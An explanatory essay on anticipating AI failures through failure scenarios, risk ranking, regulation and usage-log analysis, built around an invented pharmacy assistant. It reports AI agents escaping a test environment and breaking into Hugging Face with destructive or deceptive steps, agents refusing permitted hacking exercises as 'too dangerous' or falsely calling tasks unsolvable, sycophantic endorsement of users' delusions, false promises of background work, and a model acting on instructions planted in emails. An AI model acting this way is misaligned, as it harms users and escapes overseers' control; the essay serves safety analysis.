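# Using past usage and known weaknesses to anticipate harmful failures of AI systems

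## What is a failure scenario, and what is it made from?

A failure scenario is a written account of how an AI system could cause harm. Developers and operators write it in advance so that they can change a design, choose what to test or decide what to watch for after release. They draw mainly on records of how people have used this system or similar ones, and on known weaknesses in the technology and in the people around it. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear reactors have long worked this way. The practice is new in AI, and it takes its vocabulary from several fields that use the same words differently.

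### The parts of a scenario

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an *AI system* as one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or content filters. For tracing harm, it makes sense to use a broader definition that also includes the tools, the data, the safeguards and the people who run the system, because a failure can start or stop at any of them.

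A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected or responsible want to avoid. Losses include injury, data theft, and wrongful refusals, such as an assistant turning away someone entitled to help. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. A *weakness*, which security writers call a "vulnerability", is a known property of the technology or of people that makes a failure more likely. A *failure scenario* is a chain of events in which a use and a weakness lead to a hazard, and the hazard leads to a loss.

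Take an invented case. An online pharmacy has an assistant that runs on a language model. It answers customers, reads their emails and order records, and drafts repeat orders, and a pharmacist has to approve each draft before anything ships. One scenario for it, with a label after each part, could read:

> A customer forwards a long email thread from her clinic and asks the assistant to renew her blood-pressure tablets (*use*). The thread includes an old line from a doctor, "increase to two tablets a day", which the clinic has since withdrawn. Language models do not reliably distinguish the material they read from the instructions they should follow, and the assistant acts on the old line (*technical weakness*). A draft order for twice the right dose now awaits the pharmacist's approval (*hazard*). The pharmacist has seen only correct drafts all day and approves this one at a glance, because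 people tend to check a machine less once it has proved reliable (*human weakness*). The customer takes the tablets as labelled, faints on the stairs and breaks a hip (*loss*).

The hazard and the loss need separate names because a hazard does not always lead to a loss. If the pharmacist opens the thread and corrects the dose in a wrong draft, the pharmacy has had a *near miss*, an event that would have been an incident had one more thing gone wrong. (An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm.) Separating the hazard from the loss also gives the pharmacy several places to intervene. It could change how the model reads email, what the draft displays, or how the approval works.

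*SafeAgent* (2025), a paper on language models that act through tools, divides the chain differently, into an outcome, a trigger and a scenario. The outcome is the irreversible harm, such as a privacy leak or a financial loss. The trigger is the unsafe action that causes it, such as a command that wipes a computer's files. The scenario is only what came before the trigger, namely the user's instruction (which may be normal, vague or malicious) and the earlier steps. In the pharmacy example, the trigger would be drafting the double dose. This division suits an agent that acts alone, but it has no separate place for the pharmacist, and much of the pharmacy example happens after the model has finished its work.

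Someone who writes a failure scenario claims only that the accident could happen in the way described. This differs from a forecast, say of the number of dosing errors next year, which later events prove right or wrong. The scenario was still worth writing if the pharmacy prevents the accident from happening that way and it never occurs.

A test case is narrower than a scenario, since it consists of an input and the result a tester expects. A tester could write dozens of test cases from the pharmacy scenario, with the old line at the top or bottom of the thread, in English or Polish. None would include the inattentive pharmacist unless pharmacists took part in the test.

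An incident report, like a scenario, describes a chain of events, but nobody has to argue that the events are plausible because they have already happened. That is why *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, from CASMI, a centre for the safety of machine intelligence, puts past incidents first among the places to look for a new product's possible harms. Kristian Hammond, the Northwestern University computer scientist who wrote it and directs CASMI, also warns that a product can be so new that no earlier case resembles it.

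### Two parent traditions

Scenario planning took shape after the Second World War. Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* credits RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn with refining it into a way for groups to plan under uncertainty. Kahn's *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". His examples were about how a crisis might start a war or how a small war might grow. The definition fits the pharmacy almost unchanged, and so does a method in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded. The planner begins with a future to reach or avoid, then asks what sequence of events might lead there.

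Businesses took up the method in the 1970s through the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack ran the planning group. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that current trends would continue. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are right often enough for managers to rely on them, but fail at major shifts, when managers need them most. Shell began trying scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. By then, its managers had heard that such a crisis could come, though not when. But Shell's use of scenarios was never really about predicting the future, according to a later history in the Harvard Business Review (2013).

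Wack's account of early scenario planning is relevant to failure scenarios because the first attempts were of little use. Planners in France took two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, and gave each two values, which produced four scenarios. All four were obvious, and managers could do nothing with them. A later, more polished set drew the response "So what!" Scenarios became more useful when planners separated events that were already on their way from those still uncertain. In Wack's example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict trouble in Rishikesh within two days and in the cities downstream some days later.

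Known weaknesses play a similar part in a failure scenario. The pharmacy's model already confuses material with instructions, and its pharmacist already checks less carefully after a run of correct drafts. The analyst doesn't yet know which email will arrive, or on which day. An analyst who writes only that the assistant might get a dose wrong has written something like the first four French scenarios, which were true enough but didn't identify anything that anyone could change.

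The two kinds of scenario differ in other respects. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed how the planning literature uses the word and found that scenarios refer to outside forces and come in sets of meaningful alternatives. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, likewise describe a small number of contrasting futures. Several failure scenarios, however, can happen together. The pharmacy could send out a wrong dose, leak a medical record and refuse a legitimate order in the same week, so its analysts cannot stop at a handful of contrasting stories.

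The practice of searching for every route to harm comes from engineering, where it is called hazard analysis. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual steps. Engineers identify the hazards and their causes, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and devise ways to reduce the risk. They turn these into requirements, design the system to meet them, test it, and keep monitoring it in use. Their methods include failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they examine how each component can fail and with what effect. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start instead from the controls in the whole system and examine how those could be inadequate.

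This procedure is harder to apply to machine learning because it depends on complete knowledge of the system. The National Academies point out that data specify what a learned component does, and that no dataset covers every possible input. For example, engineers trained an image classifier to tell bears from dogs and later discovered that it relied on snow in the background.

Julitz, Schlüter and Löwer (2023), in *Scenario-based Failure Analysis of Product Systems and their Environment*, observe that scenarios are still better known from strategic planning than from failure analysis. They argue that conventional engineering methods don't sufficiently account for how a product interacts with its surroundings, and cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla's control system failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the bright sky behind it. They propose comparing the scenarios engineers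 wrote during development with later customer complaints, and adding a new scenario for each complaint that matches none. The idea is sensible, but they report no trial on a real product, and they concede that it helps only after several rounds because the databases start out empty.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The car industry has put this kind of thinking into a standard. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, while ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO (2022) lists causes such as a function misperceiving its environment, handling varied input poorly, or making decisions that differ from what people expect. It adds that these causes matter particularly for machine learning. The pharmacy scenario involves this type of hazard, because every part of the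 assistant worked as built.

The standard also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. For example, a driver may stop paying attention while the car steers, or believe that a function is on when it is off. The standard excludes deliberate abuse, and a draft of it (ISO, 2021) gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to fool the sensor in the steering wheel. A separate standard covers attacks on the vehicle's security. This separation of accidents from attacks is hard to apply to a language model. A fraudster could plant an outdated line on purpose and exploit the same weakness that let such a line double a dose by accident, so the pharmacy would benefit from studying the two together.

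In the standard, a "scenario" is roughly a description of how scenes follow one another in time, and it need not end badly (*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). Engineers sort scenarios into four areas by whether the designers know about them and whether the system can handle them safely. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) explain these areas, using the standard's 2019 predecessor, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road-safety agency. The pharmacy examples in the table are invented.

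| Area | Pharmacy example | What the designers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known and safe | A customer reorders the same tablets as last month | Keep the existing safeguards |
| 2. Known and unsafe | A forwarded thread contains an outdated dose | Change the system or restrict its use |
| 3. Unknown and unsafe | A customer pastes in a relative's prescription, which nobody at the pharmacy has thought of | Search for it by analysis, trials and simulation |
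| 4. Unknown and safe | A customer writes in Welsh, and the assistant copes although nobody has checked | Nothing; the process does not look for these |

The aim is to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and then to area 1. Somebody discovers an unsafe condition that the designers had not considered. The designers then add a countermeasure or rule out the use, show that this works, and count the condition as safe. The pharmacy might remove old messages from forwarded threads, or make the assistant show any change of dose next to the previous order. "Unknown" here means unknown to the designers. Customers may have met the problem many times, and the staff who answer complaints may have heard about it often, which is one reason to read usage records.

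Becker and colleagues drew on a federal database of fatal crashes to analyse a generic system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes on a highway. Designers know that lane markings are sometimes missing, and a common remedy is to have the car follow the vehicle in front. The crash records include drivers who swerve. Combining these facts gives a scenario in which the car follows a swerving driver. In all, the study lists four hazards, 59 triggering events that stem from technical limits, 22 that stem from foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures. It was done on paper, with no simulation or road testing, so the totals indicate how many candidates the method generates but not how many would occur on a road.

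The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that designers are unlikely ever to empty area 3. The scenarios left there add to the risk that remains after release. A shrinking area is also weak evidence of lower risk by itself. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. For example, a pharmacy could resolve a hundred cases of late delivery without addressing the one overdose. Under the standard, engineers evaluate the known hazards explicitly, use statistical testing to show that the unknown ones pose an acceptably low risk, and plan before release how they will monitor the vehicles on the road.

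*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the standard presumes engineers can complete the specification well enough before deployment. The National Academies give a reason to doubt this for what they call open worlds, where new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. They conclude that a system in such a world needs continual updating. An assistant that reads whatever customers choose to send also works in an open world. The four areas remain useful for it as long as its operators keep sorting scenarios into them after release.

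Few AI developers seem to work like this yet. *The Singapore Consensus* describes scenario analysis, threat modelling, event trees and related techniques, which are used in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control, as "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". The scientists met again in Singapore in May 2026, and their new report repeats the remark word for word. In both reports this is an expert judgement, not the result of a survey of companies. Hammond, at CASMI, has often heard organisations justify not trying at all by saying that they can't anticipate everything. Hammond wants companies to study past incidents, re-examine their own assumptions and collect scenarios from future users, even though these methods will still miss some harms, so that fewer companies can say afterwards that nobody could have guessed.

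## Which outcomes should be avoided, and who decides?

An analyst who starts from faults, as in FMEA, could easily miss the pharmacy's double dose, because nothing in the assistant was broken. STPA starts by listing losses instead. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI in *From Silos to Systems* and tried it on a warning tool for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They count anything that disregards or violates what a stakeholder values as a loss, so losses include much more than death and injury.

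The wider definition leaves more room for disagreement. STPA was developed in industries where people agree on what counts as a loss, such as a plane crash. For AI, as Rismani and colleagues point out, people dispute which outcomes are acceptable at all. The list of losses is therefore partly a choice of values, and it limits the rest of the analysis, because a team will rarely look for the causes of an outcome it didn't list.

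The list can include outcomes the team doesn't fully control. For example, the customer's fall belongs on the pharmacy's list even though the pharmacy has no control over the stairs where she faints.

### Where the list comes from

People affected by a system know of losses its developers may not think of. Rismani and colleagues prepared for the insulin case through eight months of monthly meetings with two machine-learning researchers, and for the image generators through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The machine-learning researchers could explain how the dosing algorithm learns. Someone with diabetes might add that alarms at night disrupt their sleep and, after enough bad nights, make them less willing to wear the device. For the pharmacy, the people to ask include customers, the relatives who order for them, and the pharmacists.

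Published usage policies are a quicker source. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A pharmacy that builds on a model with such terms can use them to identify one outcome to avoid, which is a customer acting on medical advice that no pharmacist saw. But these policies mostly describe what users must not do with a model, so a list copied from them will mainly cover help the model shouldn't give and will include very few cases where it refuses someone it should help.

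Laws add losses that a company might prefer to rank low, such as disclosure of health data, and past harms add losses that nobody would have thought of. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI over claims that its chatbot harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An analyst can use these complaints before any court has ruled on them, because the harm in a scenario only has to be plausible.

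The invented pharmacy might end up with five losses:

1. A customer takes a medicine or a dose that injures them.
2. A customer goes without medicine they are entitled to, because the assistant refused or stalled a legitimate order.
3. Someone with no right to know learns what a customer takes.
4. A medicine that people misuse, such as a strong painkiller, goes to someone without a valid prescription.
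5. A pharmacist has to answer to the regulator for an approval that the screen gave her no fair chance to check.

The list omits "the assistant drafts a wrong dose" because that is a hazard, which the pharmacist may still catch before it leads to a loss. The fifth loss would probably be on the list only if someone had talked to the pharmacists. Avoiding the second loss conflicts with avoiding most of the others. An assistant that refused every order would never send out a wrong dose or supply a forger, so if refusal weren't on the list, each extra refusal would seem to improve safety without doing any harm.

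### Ranking the losses

No team can work on preventing every failure at once, so teams rank them. The usual tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Its cells are coloured from green for low priority to red for high. The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which noted that standards and consultants had spread the matrix widely even though little rigorous research had tested whether it improves decisions.

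Cox compared the colours in a risk matrix with expected harm (frequency multiplied by severity). A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most of the other pairs share a colour or have colours that don't determine which hazard has the greater expected harm, and the matrix ranks some in the wrong order.

An invented example shows how these ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the pharmacy calls 10 to 100 events a year "medium" likelihood, and calls harm "moderate" if a customer is ill for 5 to 50 days and "severe" if the illness lasts longer. Wrong doses of one drug cause 90 illnesses a year of 45 days each, or 4,050 days in all. Wrong doses of another cause 11 illnesses a year of 60 days each, or 660 days. Both are "medium" in likelihood, so the second drug gets the higher rating because its harm is "severe",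 although the first causes about six times as many days of illness.

Risk matrices perform worst when more severe harms are rarer, a common pattern in safety work. Cox showed that for such risks they can be "worse than useless", because they can lead to poorer decisions than chance.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a management blog post for project managers, explains another of Cox's results, which applies to catastrophes. If both scales start at zero, and the only requirement is that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one, then no cell in the column for the rarest events can be red, including the one for rare catastrophes. Each cell in that column contains some risks that are very close to zero, and therefore smaller than some risks in the green cells, because even a terrible harm adds almost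 nothing to the expected total if it almost never happens.

A designer who colours that cell red anyway is not rating it by expected harm. This can be reasonable, since a society may care more about one accident that kills a thousand people than about a thousand accidents that each kill one. But the designer should state that judgement, because readers can't infer it from the colour.

Julian Talbot (2018) defends the risk matrix, though he concedes that it has many limitations. He values it mainly because it keeps workshop discussion on track, and that discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the colour bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is mathematically sounder when the numbers exist, but for a new AI system they often don't, and a made-up distribution can be as misleading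 as a made-up colour rating.

Carmakers use a different method, from the ISO 26262 series on faults in vehicle electronics. They assume that the fault has happened and score it in three ways. *Severity*, from 1 to 3, is how badly it could injure people. *Exposure*, from 1 to 4, is how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter. *Controllability*, from 1 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or someone else to avoid the harm. A controllability score of 1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid it, and 3 means that fewer than 90 per cent could. The standard uses a table to combine the scores, but adding them gives the same results. A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest development requirements, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

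Here are both methods applied to two of the pharmacy's losses, with invented scores. The matrix uses five-point scales and multiplies the scores, as many organisations do.

| Method | Double dose from an old email | Wrongful refusal of a repeat order |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix (severity × likelihood) | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Automotive (severity + exposure + controllability) | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, level C | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, no special level |

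The matrix ranks the refusal first because refusals happen every day, while the automotive method ranks the overdose first, largely because of controllability. A customer notices a refusal at once and can ring the pharmacy, but one who takes two tablets as the label instructs has no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

Both results depend on judgements that someone could challenge. If the pharmacy believed that its pharmacists catch 99 of every 100 wrong drafts, controllability for the overdose would fall to 1 and the total to 7, which is level A. The pharmacy would need evidence for that belief, because people pay less attention after a run of correct drafts. "Wrongful refusal" also covers cases that differ in seriousness. Refusing someone's last epilepsy tablets on a Friday evening might score 3 for severity, 2 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes level B. The pharmacy should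 split this loss into two before ranking it.

Exposure scores can also be misleading when someone is attacking the system, because they are based on the assumption that no one is deliberately making dangerous situations more frequent. That is true of icy roads, but a fraudster who finds a sentence that works when planted in an email can send it every day. For losses that someone may cause on purpose, it is safer to rank by severity and controllability and give a low exposure score little weight.

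### When is harm severe?

The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which say what they will do if a model becomes able to cause severe harm. These frameworks need a threshold for what counts as severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google DeepMind has described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and has written that society should decide whether a given harm is severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) responds that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to say what scale of harm it means. The reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

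Legislators have also begun to decide which outcomes should be avoided. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The Act sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is more than a hundred times higher.

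Developers have a practical claim to decide which outcomes to avoid, since they know their models best and have to decide before release. But they also profit from the release, while strangers bear much of the harm. It helps to separate two decisions that a framework usually makes together: how much harm counts as severe, and which abilities would make that harm likely. Companies need to make the second decision because they can test a model's abilities before release but can't test for the harm itself. OpenAI, for instance, treats a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. A developer's engineers are well placed to judge which abilities make severe harm likely, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much harm is severe. Publishing a figure for that threshold at least gives outsiders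 something more definite to dispute than a phrase like "significantly harm humanity".

All these thresholds are far above the pharmacy's losses, and one customer's broken hip wouldn't meet any of them. Operators of ordinary systems have to set their own thresholds, with some help from the law.

### What the law and the standards require

The current text of Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a documented risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must evaluate the risks from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and use monitoring data from after release to look for others. They must also consider whether the system is likely to affect children or other vulnerable groups.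 According to Springlex's annotated copy, *Article 9 Risk management system*, the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which are also the two sides of the matrix.

Providers have to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment or set a numerical threshold. In practice, the provider judges first and a regulator may later disagree. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or supplying technical information.

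The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as the car standard does, but also includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This could include a customer's AI agent ordering tablets for her in ways the pharmacy never planned for. According to *Recital 65*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the instructions for use should describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks, but a provider doesn't have to give the system extra training to deal with it.

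These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The pharmacy's assistant may fall outside both groups if it only handles orders. If it began to set doses, it could count as a medical device and come under the later date.

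One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

General-purpose models, such as the one underneath the pharmacy's assistant, come under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and they must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful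 manipulation. They also define and explain their own tiers of risk and propose which would be unacceptable, but they have to defend that choice to the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a formal standard, though the European Parliament notes that following it doesn't carry the same legal presumption of compliance.

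The closest US equivalent is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Its item MAP 5.1 comes nearer than the EU texts to describing how to build a failure scenario. Under this item, organisations estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, from expected use, past uses of AI systems in similar contexts, public incident reports, and feedback from people outside the team. A pharmacy following it would read its own complaints, and then other pharmacies' incidents, before estimating any impact.

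### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over it on 16 November. Much of the case is about what the company should have foreseen.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could find new security holes and often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, but tested them without the safeguards it puts on released products, in an environment with exploitable flaws. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that it learned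 of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants a court to order changes, restore money that people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

OpenAI had described the event in July as "unprecedented". In its reply to the suit, quoted by Associated Press, the company says California appears to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It adds that it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition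 law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving more than one company's models, which gives some support to OpenAI's objection to being singled out.

An attack can be both unprecedented and foreseeable. Perhaps no AI system had ever carried out this particular attack, while a break-in of this general kind was easy to imagine from what OpenAI knew. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and don't require anyone to have predicted each step. If every major lab has identified the challenge, as OpenAI replied, then OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it would struggle to argue under that test that nobody could have expected such a break-in.

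The suit may not settle the question, though. California is suing over unfair competition and public nuisance, and much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards. A judge could decide the case on those statements and say little about foresight.

The state cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer with fewer documents describing such scenarios. But once Article 9 applies, it will make those documents compulsory for high-risk systems in the EU.

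## What can usage records reveal about failures to come?

Once the pharmacy has listed the losses it wants to avoid, it has to work out which uses of the assistant could lead to them. Its staff can guess some, and others are probably already in its usage records, or logs, which hold the conversations, the emails the assistant read and the orders it drafted. A person can read perhaps a few hundred conversations a week, and a popular assistant can have that many in an hour, so language models now do much of the reading.

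### From logs to candidate scenarios

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They work at the British and American government institutes that test AI, the independent evaluator METR, and several universities and other organisations. Their main example comes from tests of AI agents, but most of the procedure also suits an operator like the pharmacy.

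The first step is to choose which records to study. A random sample shows what people ordinarily do, but it will contain few emergencies. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling rare but important categories more heavily, giving the example of mental health crises that make up 5 per cent of conversations. The pharmacy might take 2,000 conversations at random and add every one in which a pharmacist rejected or corrected a draft, because many of those were near misses. It has to keep the two sets separate, because only the random one can be used to estimate how common anything is.

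The pharmacy then removes names, addresses and order numbers. Making the records anonymous is hard because a rare disease and the name of a village can together identify a customer, and a record is useless without the drug and the dose.

Analysts should read some of the records before automating anything. Dubois and colleagues warn that analysts tend to rush this step. When one model scored lower than they expected on a series of hacking exercises, they read the transcripts and found AI agents declining key steps as "too dangerous". They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to see how often this happened, but missed many refusals because models refuse in so many different ways.

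They then used an *AI judge*, a language model that reads usage records and labels what happened. A judge needs a definition of each label, with examples. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" label, which can catch problems nobody has thought of. They ask the judge to cite the passage it relied on, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Some judges also start doing the task they are supposed to grade. With careless instructions, the pharmacy's judge could answer the customer's question about her tablets instead of labeling the conversation.

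The judge also needs to be tested against people who label the same records, ideally without seeing its answers. In the hacking example, a judge chose the correct label from four options for 99 per cent of 400 records. While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up by claiming a task was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of refusal. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but to spot an outdated dose, the pharmacy's judge would need information about what the clinic currently prescribes, which may not be in the record. Dubois and colleagues concede that much of their advice rests on informal experience, and that it is still unclear how many records a test needs.

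Finally, software groups similar flagged records, people read examples from each group, and the analysts try to turn each group into a scenario. The pharmacy's results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Group of flagged conversations | What people find in the examples | Candidate scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The drafted dose differs from the last order (60) | Most follow a real change by the doctor, but in seven the assistant took the dose from an old email | An outdated dose in a forwarded thread leads to an overdose |
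| The customer orders for someone else (45) | Most are carers, but the assistant sometimes lists the patient's other medicines | A man collecting his brother's inhaler learns that his brother takes HIV drugs |
| The customer repeats a request three times or more (38) | The assistant keeps asking for a prescription number that is already on file | A customer gives up and runs out of epilepsy tablets |
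| The customer writes after midnight (52) | Nothing connects these except the hour | None |

Usage records show how a system was used and often show the hazard. They seldom include an explanation of the weakness and rarely show the loss, so analysts have to supply both and argue that the chain from use to loss is plausible.

### Clio

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do much of this across millions of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. Another model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and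 a last model removes any description that still contains private information. Staff browse the remaining descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio recovered the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier.

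Grouping conversations can expose problems that no single conversation reveals. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the requests came from a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with the output of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

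Anthropic's staff do read some conversations, however. When they use Clio to enforce the company's rules, they switch off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised employees may then read the flagged conversations. Staff needed to do this in the spam case, because a group's description can show that something looks odd but can't establish what the accounts were doing.

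Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, later used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort beliefs was rated severe in 0.076 per cent, or about 1 conversation in 1,300.

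One group of users in the usage records is already close to a failure scenario. These users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were stalking them, and they asked the assistant about everyday coincidences. The assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with larger suspicions. The case already includes a use, a weakness (a model's tendency to agree with people) and a hazard (a delusion that the assistant has endorsed), so an analyst would only have to add what such a user might do next.

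### Starting from unhappy users

Clio's groups show what people are doing, but an analyst still has to decide which groups deserve attention. OpenAI has tried starting from the user's reaction. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused it (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

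In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake, and kept insisting on it when the user objected. In another, a user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work on a task in the background and deliver it by certain times, although it could do neither.

The third example is the most useful for writing scenarios. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could have meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows, with no warning or backup, and the user ran it and lost everything. The code would have looked acceptable to anyone reading it beforehand, and the failure showed up only because the user complained. The pharmacy could borrow this case, since a customer who writes "cancel my repeat" may mean only one of her four medicines.

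Sheahan reports that unhappy conversations were twice as likely as others to break the rules, but doesn't give the underlying rates, so the share that did could still be small. If 1 per cent of other conversations broke the rules, 2 per cent of the unhappy ones would, and in the remaining 98 per cent people would be annoyed for some other reason. It is still sensible to check the unhappy conversations first.

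Sheahan also compared three of OpenAI's models as judges, on a test set in which problems were more common than in ordinary use. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings. Letting a judge reason for longer helped less than using a better model. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for the job, and expects detection to keep improving as models do.

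The main gap in this method is that some failures please the user, and a better judge won't fix that. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. People may feel better when they're told their suspicions are correct. The customer with the outdated dose would also have been satisfied, since the assistant was quick and polite and the order arrived on time.

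### Rare failures and false alarms

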